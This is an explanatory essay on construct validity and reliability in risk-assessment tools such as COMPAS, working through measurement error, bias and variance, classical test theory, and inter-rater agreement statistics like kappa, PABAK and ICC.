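# Construct validity and construct reliability in risk-assessment and automated decision tools

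## What risk-assessment tools try to measure

Risk-assessment tools are standard procedures that turn information about a person or family into a score, which an official uses to help decide what to do. Judges, parole boards, child protection agencies, homelessness services and benefit offices all use them. Some are paper checklists and some are statistical models that run on government databases. The official usually wants to know something that nobody can look up at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a child is in danger at home, and uses the score as a substitute. Construct reliability and construct validity are two criteria for judging such scores, and they come from measurement theory, which developed mainly in psychology and the social sciences.

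### The tools

Criminal courts first use these tools before trial, to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. At sentencing and parole, the tools estimate whether the person will reoffend over the next few years. Probation and prison staff also use the scores to decide how closely to supervise someone and which treatment to offer.

Risk-assessment instruments vary in length and in the information they use. CSG Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (2020), a guide that condenses a 2013 review of American validation studies, lists 19 standardized instruments and 47 that are specific to particular jurisdictions. They range from 4 to 130 items. Some rely on what people report about themselves, some combine an interview with official records, and some use only the file. The Public Safety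 Assessment, a common pretrial tool in the United States, uses age, charges and court history, with no interview. Even a file-only tool can involve human judgment, because, as CSG Justice Center warns, staff may interpret the same official records differently.

Child welfare agencies use scores to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In some places the score comes from a checklist that a caseworker fills in, and in others, including Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model computes it from records the county already holds. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a worry that these models may simply flag the families who have the most contact with social services.

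Housing services have far fewer places than applicants, so they rank homeless people. The best-known American tool, the VI-SPDAT, is a questionnaire that a worker completes with each applicant, and the answers add up to a score meant to reflect vulnerability.

Benefit systems rely most heavily on records. The British government uses wage data to work out a claimant's income for Universal Credit, a monthly welfare payment. The department that runs Universal Credit has also used a model to pick out claims that might be fraudulent. According to Coston, the model's developers could not observe fraud, which depends on intent, so they used inaccuracy in the claim instead, which also counted honest mistakes.

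### From a construct to a score

A *construct* is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as depression, socioeconomic status, or the risk of recidivism (returning to crime). *Operationalization* is the procedure that turns a construct into data and a score. It relies on a *measurement model*, which states the link between the construct and the observable data, along with the assumptions behind that link.

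*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know a person's socioeconomic status, s. The researcher may use income, i, as a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for an unobservable one. The simplest measurement model sets s = i. If the researcher also assumes that the recorded income, î, contains no error, then î = i, and so s = î, which treats recorded income as a measure of status. Other models are possible, since income might track status only loosely, and wealth, education and occupation also matter. Setting s = i would greatly underestimate the status of an artist with a fortune and hardly any income.

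COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) relies on the same kind of inference, but with more steps. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998 for use by courts, prisons and probation offices. The full assessment has 41 scales, most of which describe needs such as housing or drug treatment. The scale discussed here is General Recidivism Risk.

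Northpointe's COMPAS tool is meant to measure a person's risk of recidivism. Treating this risk as a single construct assumes that all reoffending, from shoplifting to assault, lies on one scale. Northpointe partly acknowledges this problem by offering a separate scale for violent recidivism.

Next the developers need an event that they can count, the *recorded outcome*. Jacobs and Wallach quote the company's 2017 guide, which defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." Northpointe's earlier *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) had "offense" instead of "arrest". Arrests and offenses differ because police miss many offenders and arrest some people who have done nothing. But an offense enters the data only when police or a court record it, so the 2012 wording probably meant some official record too. Other documents also vary in the outcome they use. Lansing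 (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, describes the scale as predicting rearrest over two years, while two of Northpointe's validation studies in Michigan used convictions. The Michigan *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) uses arrest within three years for a related scale on violent felonies.

Whichever version an agency uses, it assumes that official records track offending well enough. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, points out that many crimes go unreported. The agency also assumes that two years is the right window and that an arrest for a minor theft should count the same as one for robbery. The two years start on the day of the assessment, so a person who spends half of that time in custody has less chance to be arrested. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, a law article on how developers build these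 tools, Eaglin argues that such design decisions involve normative judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment. That seems right at least for the choice of outcome, since developers can't determine from data alone which crimes a court ought to care about.

The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a short profile for practitioners, says the assessment has 137 items, takes 60 minutes and requires an interview. Criminal history comes from official records and much of the rest from the person. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) says that people may fill in the self-report section alone, have an interviewer read the questions out word for word, or answer in a "guided discussion". Northpointe calls all of these methods valid, which assumes that people give the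 same answers about their friends and drug use on a form as they do face to face with an official. Northpointe doesn't assume that people answer honestly, and the assessment includes a "Lie Scale" and a test for random answering.

The software combines the items into a raw score. For general recidivism the main ingredients are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. A regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights which best tracked the recorded outcome in past cases, supplies the formula. Jacobs and Wallach note that its full details are not readily available, but Northpointe has published the form of the violence scale:

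violent recidivism risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each w is a weight estimated from past cases. Northpointe gives the example of a hypothetical 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33. He has five prior arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offenses, which put him in the top decile for history of violence. But he is only in the third decile for violent risk, because his age and clean supervision record lower the sum. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would be in the eighth. Using the model therefore assumes that the weights from past cases hold for new people in other places, and that a year of age offsets the same amount of violent history for everyone.

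Last, the software converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe ranked the scores of a norm group, a reference sample of 7,381 assessments, and divided them into ten roughly equal groups called deciles. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. On the general scale, a raw score of 0.1 gives a 7 and a raw score of 0.3 gives an 8, so a small difference can move someone from medium to high. The deciles also cover unequal ranges of raw score. The top decile covers 1.3 points, more than deciles 5 to 9 combined.

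A decile ranks a person's risk against a norm group. Someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the group and riskier than 30 percent, but neither figure gives the chance of a new arrest. The agency can choose among eight norm groups, such as men in jail or women on probation, so identical answers can produce different scores. Northpointe warns in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that if the norm group were very violent, a low decile would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. It also says that the scales identify high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, and it expects staff to disagree with the computed result in about a tenth of cases. A judge who relies on the score for one defendant assumes that the defendant resembles the group.

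### Two criteria from psychological testing

Psychologists faced the problem of measuring unobservable things long before courts used risk-assessment software. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what developers should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four types of validity. Content validity concerns whether the questions cover the subject. Predictive validity concerns whether scores agree with an outside criterion measured later, and concurrent validity concerns whether they agree with one measured at the same time. The fourth type was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl called the committee's "chief innovation" in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The idea began in a subcommittee studying projective techniques, such as inkblot tests, which have no obvious outside criterion. Cronbach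 and Meehl proposed setting out what theory predicts about the construct and then checking whether the scores match those predictions.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made this easier to test in 1959. They proposed that measures of one trait by different methods should agree, and that measures of different traits should not agree merely because they share a method. They treated reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring and validity as agreement between independent ones. In the 1980s the testing researcher Samuel Messick widened the concept of validity again, arguing that it also depends on the consequences of using a score.

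Jacobs and Wallach applied these ideas to fairness in computing. They argue that many of the harms researchers have found in computational systems result directly from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization. In one of their cases, an American health care model chose patients for extra support by predicting the cost of their care, though the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need. Because access to care also affects cost, Black patients had generated different costs from white patients with similar needs, and only 18 percent of the patients the model selected were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this. Coston observes that a model can pass an evaluation against the same proxy by predicting the proxy accurately, even if it is wrong about the intended target.

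It is less clear how widely the thesis applies. Jacobs and Wallach argue from a few well-known cases and do not count harms, so their claim that mismatches cause "many" of them is a judgment. They also follow Messick in treating consequences as part of validity, and by that definition almost any harm from a score can count as a failure of validity. The health care case supports the narrower claim that a mismatch can cause harm even when the accuracy figures look good, which is enough to justify the tests.

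In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, Northpointe holds that construct validity is relevant only to the needs scales, and defends the risk scales by their predictive validity, the degree to which scores predict relevant outcomes. This position is coherent as long as everyone reads the score as a forecast of arrest. But judges and parole boards care about crime, and when they read the score as the likelihood that a person will commit a crime, they assume a link between arrest and offending. Testing how well the scores predict arrests cannot verify that link.

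*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same authors, divides the chain more finely, into the broad idea, the explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. It adapts a framework from political science to the evaluation of generative AI. In COMPAS the explicit definition is the sentence about a new arrest within two years. People with no statistical training, including defendants, can argue about that sentence, but few of them could usefully challenge a set of regression weights.

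Jacobs and Wallach explain the two criteria with questions borrowed from the political scientist Kevin Quinn and colleagues: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Reliability concerns whether a man gets the same decile if staff assess him twice and nothing about him has changed. Validity concerns whether a high decile reflects his risk of committing crimes or something else, such as how heavily police patrol his street.

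The phrase "construct reliability" also has an unrelated use in structural equation modelling, a family of methods that estimate unobserved factors from people's answers to several questions. There it often names composite reliability, the share of the variance in a summed score that one underlying factor explains. With the factor's variance set to 1, the formula is

ρ = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

where λ is the strength of each question's link to the factor and θ is the leftover variance of each question. Four questions with λ = 0.8 and θ = 0.36 give 10.24 / (10.24 + 1.44), or about 0.88. In *Privacy by Voice* (2026), a study of how young people protect their privacy around voice assistants, the researchers report this statistic under the heading "Construct Reliability and Validity" and treat 0.70 as the acceptable level. Composite reliability needs only one round of answers. A questionnaire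 could reach 0.88 and still give the same person a different score a month later.

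## Random error, systematic error and the comparison with variance and bias

A score that changes from one month to the next for no good reason contains error, and so does a score that comes out wrong by the same amount every time. Measurement theorists write both into one equation. If staff measure the same case several times, the n-th result is

xₙ = t + eₙ

where t is the true value of the thing they want to measure and eₙ is the *measurement error* on that occasion. Jacobs and Wallach introduce the equation with a person's height. The ruler tilts, or the reader rounds to the nearest mark, and each reading comes out slightly different. If these errors average zero, the mean of many readings closes in on the true height. Error that changes between readings and averages out is *random error*. *Systematic error* stays when somebody repeats the measurement.

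Shoes cause random error in height measurements if a person wears boots on some days and goes barefoot on others, and systematic error if the person always wears the same boots, because every reading is then too high. Similarly, in risk assessment, if one harsh caseworker always assesses the same family, the harshness is a systematic error for that family. If the agency sends a randomly chosen worker each time, the differences between workers become random error. Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends on what counts as repeating the measurement, which might mean a new worker, a new interview, or a second run of the software on the same file. A second run repeats any mistake in the program, so a benefit system that counts two monthly wages as one month's income will do so again on the same records.

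Subtracting the true value from the score also requires a scale on which differences mean something. Lauderdale (2022), in *Pragmatic Social Measurement*, a draft textbook on measuring concepts in social science, defines error separately for other scales. A measurement on a categorical scale is either right or wrong, while a ranking can be too high, correct or too low, but the size of its error has no clear meaning. COMPAS deciles are only rankings, so averages and variances are better suited to the raw scores or estimated probabilities than to the deciles.

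### How the squared error splits in two

Suppose staff score one person N times while nothing about the person changes, and let x̄ be the average of the N scores. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared distance from the true value:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xₙ − t)²

Adding x̄ and taking it away again changes nothing, so each error has two parts:

xₙ − t = (xₙ − x̄) + (x̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives

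(xₙ − t)² = (xₙ − x̄)² + 2(xₙ − x̄)(x̄ − t) + (x̄ − t)²

Now average over all N scores. In the middle term, (x̄ − t) is the same for every score and can move outside the sum, leaving the average of (xₙ − x̄). That average is zero, because the scores above the mean cancel the scores below it. The middle term disappears:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xₙ − x̄)² + (x̄ − t)² = variance + bias²

*Variance* is the spread of the scores around their average, and *bias* is the gap between that average and the true value. Strictly, bias is the gap that would remain after very many scorings, because the average of a few scores, x̄, still contains some random error.

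In a hypothetical example, two tools each estimate a person's chance of a new offense five times. The person's true chance is 30 percent, and the agency flags anyone who scores 35 or more.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 20, 30, 40, 25, 35 | 39, 40, 41, 40, 40 |
| Average | 30 | 40 |
| Bias | 0 | 10 |
| Variance | 50 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error | 50 | 100.4 |
| Times flagged | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

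Tool A's errors are −10, 0, 10, −5 and 5. They add up to zero, and their squares average 50. Tool B's errors are 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10. Their squares average 100.4, which is the squared bias (10²) plus the variance (0.4). The agency should leave a person whose true score is 30 alone, but Tool A flags this person in two scorings out of five, and Tool B does so every time. Someone who asks for a fresh assessment after a bad result from Tool A has a fair chance of a different answer. With Tool B, a fresh assessment wouldn't help, and the consistent results could easily make the tool look trustworthy.

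Averaging repeated measurements reduces variance but not bias. If an agency averages k independent scorings, the expected squared error is bias² + variance/k, so a second scoring reduces Tool A's error from 50 to 25 and Tool B's from 100.4 to 100.2. Lauderdale concludes that, for the same total error, it's better for the error to come from unreliability, because more data can reduce it. But Lauderdale adds that only the total error matters when an agency scores each person once.

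The tool with the lower total error doesn't always make better decisions. If the agency moves its cutoff to 25, it should flag this person. Tool B then flags them all five times and Tool A only four times, though Tool B still has twice the mean squared error. An upward bias doesn't cause a wrong decision about someone who really is above the cutoff, but mean squared error treats all errors of the same size alike, wherever the cutoff is.

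### Classical test theory and the reliability coefficient

In practice agencies rarely score one person many times. They have many people, each scored once or twice, and they want to know how much of the difference between people is real. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth faced a similar problem with the marking of essays. Edgeworth proposed treating the average mark from competent critics as the true one, and each critic's departure from it as error. *Classical test theory* grew out of this idea, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave it its standard form in 1968. It writes the score of a randomly chosen person as

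X = T + E

where T is the person's *true score*, the average that the person would get over endless independent repeats, and E is random error.

The *true score* T is different from the true value t. The person in the example has a true value of 30 but a true score of 40 on Tool B, because Tool B's results for that person average 40. Classical test theory includes the bias in the true score. In *Latent variables*, a chapter on psychological measurement, Borsboom (2009) objects that the theory therefore doesn't adequately represent the attribute that a test is meant to measure. In *Anticipating, avoiding, and alleviating measurement error*, Zwanenburg and Qureshi (2019) similarly argue that defining truth by the measurement procedure detaches validity from the meaning of the construct. The theory is still useful for reliability, as long as the true score isn't mistaken for the true value.

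For any two quantities, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances plus twice their covariance (a measure of how far the two move together). Classical test theory assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores, so the covariance is zero and

var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

The *reliability coefficient* is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

ρ = var(T) / var(X)

If true scores have a variance of 64 and errors a variance of 36, observed scores have a variance of 100 and ρ is 0.64. Nobody can observe T, but two independent scorings of the same people share T and nothing else. Their covariance is therefore var(T), and if both rounds have the same error variance, the correlation between them equals ρ.

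Reliability limits how well a score can correlate with anything else. Let Y be a criterion that somebody has measured perfectly. Since X = T + E, the covariance of X with Y is the covariance of T with Y plus the covariance of E with Y. Random error has nothing to do with Y, so the last part is zero. Dividing by the standard deviations σ to turn covariances into correlations gives

r(X, Y) = r(T, Y) × σ(T)/σ(X) = r(T, Y) × √ρ

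A correlation can't exceed 1, so r(X, Y) can't exceed √ρ. With a reliability of 0.64, the limit is 0.80. LibreTexts' *Measurement*, a statistics textbook section, gives a less exact version of this rule, that reliability determines the upper limit to validity, where "validity" means the correlation with a criterion. Few risk scores are likely to come near the limit. With the same reliability, if true scores correlate at 0.50 with the criterion, observed scores will correlate at 0.40.

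Random error in the criterion lowers the ceiling further. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.81, the highest possible correlation is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. Researchers can also divide an observed correlation by the square roots of both reliabilities to estimate what it would have been without random error. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued in 1999 that researchers should do this routinely when testing theories. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) replies that the corrected figures are not correlations between constructs, which follows from the definition of the true score. Suppose heavy policing in a neighborhood raises both a resident's risk score, through past arrests, and the chance of a new arrest. The policing affects both true scores, so the correction enlarges the correlation without removing the distortion.

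The ceiling also requires errors in the score to be unrelated to the criterion. If a clerk adds a stranger's convictions to someone's file, and the same file later supplies the outcome, the score and the outcome can correlate more strongly than the formula allows. Studies of risk tools usually report AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than one without it). Random error pushes AUC toward 0.5 as well, but the square-root formula applies only to correlations.

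### Which errors count against validity

Jacobs and Wallach, citing the political scientist Simon Jackman, describe construct reliability as roughly analogous to precision (the inverse of variance) and construct validity to statistical unbiasedness. By this comparison, Tool A is valid but unreliable, and Tool B is reliable but invalid.

Lauderdale ties validity to total error instead, measured by the mean squared error, so a measure with a large bias or a large variance has low validity. By this definition neither tool is very valid, but Tool A is the better of the two. Some other writers use the word in much the same way. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Accuracy (i.e., Validity)*, a training page for researchers, equates validity with accuracy and states that measurements with a lot of random error will not represent the true value. Zwanenburg and Qureshi define validity as the fit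 between an estimate and the meaning of the construct, which makes reliability one form of validity.

Methodologists have long disagreed about whether random error makes scores less valid. Adcock and Collier (2001) describe both positions in *Measurement Validity*, an article for political scientists. Some methodologists hold that validity concerns only systematic error, which has a consistent direction, so unreliable scores can be valid if they are right on average. Others don't consider scores valid if they contain a lot of random error, so for them reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Adcock and Collier don't take a side, though they concentrate on systematic error in their own work.

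The better usage probably depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose a state uses Tool A to estimate the average risk of 10,000 prisoners. If the errors are independent, the random error in that average has a standard deviation of √50/100, or about 0.07 points, which hardly matters. Tool B would be off by 10 points however many prisoners the state scored. A researcher studying groups therefore mostly needs an unbiased tool. A judge normally has one score for one defendant, and calling Tool A valid does little for a defendant who got a 40 through random error. For decisions about individuals, Lauderdale's usage seems closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a score is right. Separate figures for bias and variance are still useful because the remedies differ. More scorings or clearer instructions can reduce variance, while reducing bias usually requires changing what the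 tool measures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The formulas for bias and mean squared error both contain the true value t, which nobody can observe for a construct. The formula for variance doesn't contain t, so an evaluator can estimate a tool's variance, but not its bias, by scoring people repeatedly with that tool.

For risk, it is not obvious what t refers to. Lauderdale discusses a bent penny that came up heads 40 times in 100 flips. The long-run share of heads is a sensible quantity, but it depends on the penny, how it is flipped and the surface it lands on. A person's chance of a new offense likewise depends on housing, work and supervision after release, and each person goes through the two years only once. The 30 percent in the worked example is therefore an assumption that nobody could check for one individual.

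Evaluators can instead compare a score with the rate of offending among the people who received it, but the two can match even when the score is wrong for every person. If 30 percent of the people who score 30 go on to offend, half of them might have had a true chance of 10 percent and the other half 50 percent, so that every score was wrong by 20 points.

Comparing the score with another measure of the same construct can help, but Lauderdale points out that the benchmark's errors generally need to be smaller than the score's. Subtracting one measure from the other cancels any error they share, so two measures can agree closely and both be wrong. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists who use AI to turn text and images into data, warn that agreement between leading AI models may only show that they make the same mistakes, because the models have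 similar designs and overlapping training data. Two risk tools built on arrest records could agree for a similar reason. Dell and Rambachan recommend that experts carefully label a random sample by an explicit written rule, and that researchers use this sample to estimate the model's errors and correct for them. The method works even when the model is badly biased, but it needs a rule that a person can apply to each case, and no expert can look at a defendant and write down the correct probability of a new offense.

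**Bias in individual cases.** Suppose five people all have a true value of 30, and Tool C scores them 20, 30, 40, 25 and 35. These are the same scores Tool A gave, so the two tools look identical when each person is scored only once. If staff score everyone again and the scores vary unpredictably, the error is random. If the first person gets 20 again and the third gets 40 again, each has a personal bias that averages out across the five. Lauderdale warns that random error and personal bias are indistinguishable without repeated measures. Automated tools that run on stored records give the same score each time they process the same file, so every error is systematic for that person, even if the errors look like random scatter across the population. The person scored 40 would get 40 on every run, even if the average error were zero.

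Lauderdale gives the example of a measure that adds the same constant to everyone's true value. The measure is biased, but it still ranks people correctly and has a correlation of 1 with the true values. If a housing agency offers twenty apartments to the twenty highest scorers, adding 10 points to every applicant's score doesn't change who gets an offer. Applicants' deciles don't change either, provided the norm group's scores are also 10 points higher. The constant does harm when an agency applies a fixed cutoff or reads the score as a probability.

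A tool can also compress scores toward the middle of the scale. Suppose it halves everyone's distance from 50, so that someone with a true score of 30 gets 40 and someone with a true score of 70 gets 60. In a population that averages 50, the overall bias is zero and the ranking is perfect, but almost every individual score is wrong.

Random error is worse for rankings. Lauderdale calculates Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, for normally distributed scores at different correlations between the measure and the true value. At a correlation of 0.9, tau is 0.72, so 14 percent of pairs are still in the wrong order. At 0.5, tau is 0.33, and a third of pairs are in the wrong order. Tool B may well be the better choice for an agency that only ranks people.

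A tool's reliability coefficient depends on how much the people tested differ from each other, as well as on measurement error. Statistical precision depends only on the error variance of repeated measurements. Tool A has an error variance of 50, and so a precision of 1/50, in both of the following settings. If a county uses it on all its defendants, whose true scores have a variance of 200, its reliability is 200/250, or 0.80. If a prison uses it only on people already classed as high risk, whose true scores have a variance of 50, its reliability is 50/100, or 0.50. The ceiling on its correlations with other variables is 0.89 in the county and 0.71 in the prison.

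This makes it risky to compare coefficients from different populations, or to carry one over from a validation study to a new site. The *standard error of measurement*, the square root of the error variance, avoids the problem. It is about 7 points for Tool A in both places. An official can use it to see that a score 3 points above the cutoff is well within the tool's usual random error. It assumes that the error is about the same size for everyone, but tests often measure people at the extremes less precisely than people in the middle.

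Nobody can calculate a score's error until someone has decided what the score should measure. Zwanenburg and Qureshi make this a condition of evaluating error. Each case must have one true value, and a vague construct allows several. If a judge takes "risk" to mean the chance of a violent crime and the developer takes it to mean the chance of any arrest, the same score has two different errors, and no statistic can determine which is the real one.

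Jacobs and Wallach include such questions in construct validity, along with the consequences of using a score. They treat validity as a matter of degree and require reasoning to support it. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017), in *Validity and Truth*, argue for a much narrower concept, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. This definition excludes consequences and sets no fixed amount of error that makes a test invalid, so a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy is still a valid measure of weight. Neither position reduces validity to unbiasedness, and Jacobs and Wallach claim only a rough analogy between the two.

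### Two other meanings of bias and variance

Machine learning has a well-known *bias-variance trade-off*, which uses the same algebra for something else. There the repetition consists of training the model again on a new sample of past cases. For a person with characteristics z, the expected squared error of the prediction is

(average prediction − f(z))² + variance of the predictions + noise

where the average and the variance run over possible training samples, f(z) is the actual rate of the recorded outcome among people like this one, and the noise is whatever no prediction could remove. Simple models tend to miss real patterns, which gives them bias. Flexible models tend to follow accidents of the particular sample, which gives them variance, and developers look for a compromise.

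An installed tool with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it processes the same file, so its variance over rescorings is zero. It may still have a large variance in the machine-learning sense, because a different sample of past cases would have produced different weights. Lauderdale gives a related warning about *over-fitting*, that developers who tune a measure on the same benchmark data they use to test it will generally underestimate its error. They can avoid this by keeping some cases aside for testing.

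Machine-learning bias also differs from systematic error in its target. It is the distance from the rate of the recorded outcome, so a model of arrests can have no bias in this sense and still be badly biased as a measure of offending. Construct reliability and construct validity have no built-in trade-off. Clearer scoring instructions can improve both, just as having people take off their shoes does for height measurements.

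"Bias" can also mean unfairness to a group, and in public debate about algorithms it usually does. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, use the word for the derogatory stereotypes and unequal outcomes that language software can produce. They treat this bias as a construct whose measures can be unreliable or invalid. For example, one widely used test of word associations sometimes gives contradictory results when researchers swap in a similar list of words. Lumen Learning's *What Diminishes Reliability, Validity, And Power?*, a course text, describes a usage between the statistical and the social one, in which "bias" refers to systematic errors linked to group membership. Keeping the statistical meaning for "bias" and using "disparity" or "discrimination" for unequal treatment avoids confusion, because a tool with no overall bias can still produce a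 disparity, while a bias that is the same for everyone need not produce one.

### Errors that differ between groups

Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which Toma and colleagues found that both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If a researcher tries to correct the data by subtracting the average overstatement from everyone's reported height, the errors will average zero overall, but men will still come out too tall on average and women too short. This error is systematic within each group, so collecting more profiles from the same sites won't remove it.

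The same can happen with risk scores. If a tool adds 5 points for everyone in one group and subtracts 5 for everyone in another group of the same size, the overall bias is zero. Two people with a true value of 32, one from each group, get 37 and 27. With a cutoff of 35, the agency flags only the first, however often it repeats the scoring. The groups needn't be the same size. If a fifth of the population gets 8 points too many and the rest get 2 points too few, the average error is still zero, but the smaller group's error is four times as large. An evaluator who calculates bias only for the whole population will miss both cases.

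Evaluators therefore need to estimate the error separately for each group, which is again difficult without the true values. A gap between two groups' average scores could come from a real difference in risk, a difference in error, or both, and as Lauderdale notes, evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone. Random error can also differ between groups. Suppose a tool is unbiased for everyone but has a variance of 50 for people with thin or patchy records and 0.4 for people with complete ones. Among people with a true value of 30, the agency would wrongly flag many from the first group and almost nobody from the second. A comparison of average errors would not reveal this difference, because the tool is unbiased for both groups.

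## How to test reliability

Evaluators test reliability by scoring the same cases more than once and comparing the results. A comparison can only reveal random error from something that changed between the scorings, so rerunning an installed formula on the same file reveals almost nothing. Having two caseworkers score the same family separately reveals differences between caseworkers. If one caseworker scores the family twice, a few weeks apart, the comparison reveals passing changes in the family's answers and in the caseworker's judgment. Developers can also rebuild the model on another sample of past cases, or with other defensible design choices, and see whether the family's score changes.

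### Two raters on the same case

*Inter-rater reliability* is agreement between different people who score the same case. *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset* (Räz, 2024) describes the usual design, in which at least two trained raters score everyone in a sample and the evaluator compares their answers on each item and the resulting risk predictions. The raters have to work independently. Comparing items as well as totals helps because disagreements can cancel out in the total. For example, two officers may both reach a total of 8 when one has counted a drug problem and the other unstable housing.

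Measured agreement between raters also depends on how much material they share. If both score the same written file, their scores differ only because they read it differently. If they interview the person separately, their scores may also differ because they ask the questions differently or because the person's answers change between interviews. Studies with a shared file will therefore tend to find better agreement than an agency gets in practice. Vague questions reduce agreement too. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020), a review of why risk tools give inconsistent predictions, mentions a Pennsylvania questionnaire with a yes-or-no question about whether a parolee has ever had a drug or alcohol problem. It doesn't define "problem", so two interviewers who explain the word differently could easily record different answers.

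Jacobs and Wallach leave inter-rater reliability out of their version of construct reliability, considering it important for qualitative methods but less immediately relevant for quantitative ones. That is reasonable for the formula alone, but people often compile the inputs, as Räz points out, and can make mistakes before the formula runs. To catch those errors, an evaluator has to compile the inputs again from the person or the original documents.

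### Percent agreement, kappa and PABAK

Suppose two raters each sort n people into "high risk" and "not high risk". Both mark a people high, and both mark d people not high. Only the first rater marks another b people high, and only the second marks another c people high. *Percent agreement* is the share of people with matching labels:

P = (a + d) / n

Raters who guessed would also agree sometimes, and more often if they gave nearly everyone the same label. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If the first rater marks r people high and the second marks s people high, the agreement to expect by chance is

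C = (r × s + (n − r) × (n − s)) / n²

and kappa is

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) replaces a and d with their average, and b and c with theirs. Both raters then mark exactly half the people high, so C is always 0.5 and the formula shrinks to

PABAK = 2P − 1

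Two groups of 100 people show how far these statistics can diverge.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark high | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first marks high | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second marks high | 5 | 5 |
| Neither marks high | 85 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement C | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the proportion of people they rate the same and C is the proportion expected by chance. For example, suppose two raters mark people as high or low risk in two groups of 100, and they agree on 90 people in each group. In group 1, each rater marks 10 people high, so C is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. In group 2, each rater marks 50 people high, so C is 0.50 and kappa is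 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

Räz's claim that kappa underestimates reliability when one label is much more common than the other seems too strong. When one rater marks a person high, the chance that the other rater agrees is 50 percent in group 1 and 90 percent in group 2. That difference matters to a defendant in group 1 who faces detention because of a high label, but it does not show up in percent agreement or PABAK. Like the reliability coefficient in the previous section, kappa falls when the people in a sample differ little from each other. PABAK depends only on how often the raters disagree.

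The statisticians who proposed PABAK also worked out how it relates to kappa:

κ = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The *prevalence index*, PI, is (a − d)/n. The *bias index*, BI, is (b − c)/n, which is large when one rater is harsher than the other. In group 1, PI is −0.80 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44 again. For a given rate of agreement, kappa falls as PI moves away from 0 and rises as BI does. Suppose two raters agree on 60 people out of 100, 30 with each label. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.20. If the same rater is the harsher one in all 40, kappa is 0.31, though the raters still agree on only 60 people. Räz recommends publishing both indices and PABAK alongside kappa. Publishing the full table of counts would be better still, since readers can calculate everything else from it.

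Estimates of kappa are also imprecise in small studies. A rough standard error is √(P(1 − P)/n) / (1 − C). With 100 people in each group, this gives 0.17 for group 1 and 0.06 for group 2, so the plausible range for kappa runs from about 0.12 to 0.77 in group 1 and from 0.68 to 0.92 in group 2. An agency that rarely gives the high label needs a much larger study to estimate kappa with the same precision.

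### Agreement and consistency between scores

Kappa compares labels. For scores on a scale, evaluators mostly use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. It is the reliability coefficient again, with the differences between raters as a separate term. There are two main versions:

ICC for agreement = var(people) / (var(people) + var(raters) + var(residual))

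ICC for consistency = var(people) / (var(people) + var(residual))

Here var(raters) is the variance due to some raters giving higher scores overall than others, and var(residual) is the remaining variance. Suppose one rater gives three people 20, 40 and 60, and another gives them 30, 50 and 70. The second rater's scores are always 10 points higher, so the residual variance is 0. The variance between people is 400 and the variance between raters is 50. The ICC for consistency is therefore 1, and the ICC for agreement is 400/450, or 0.89.

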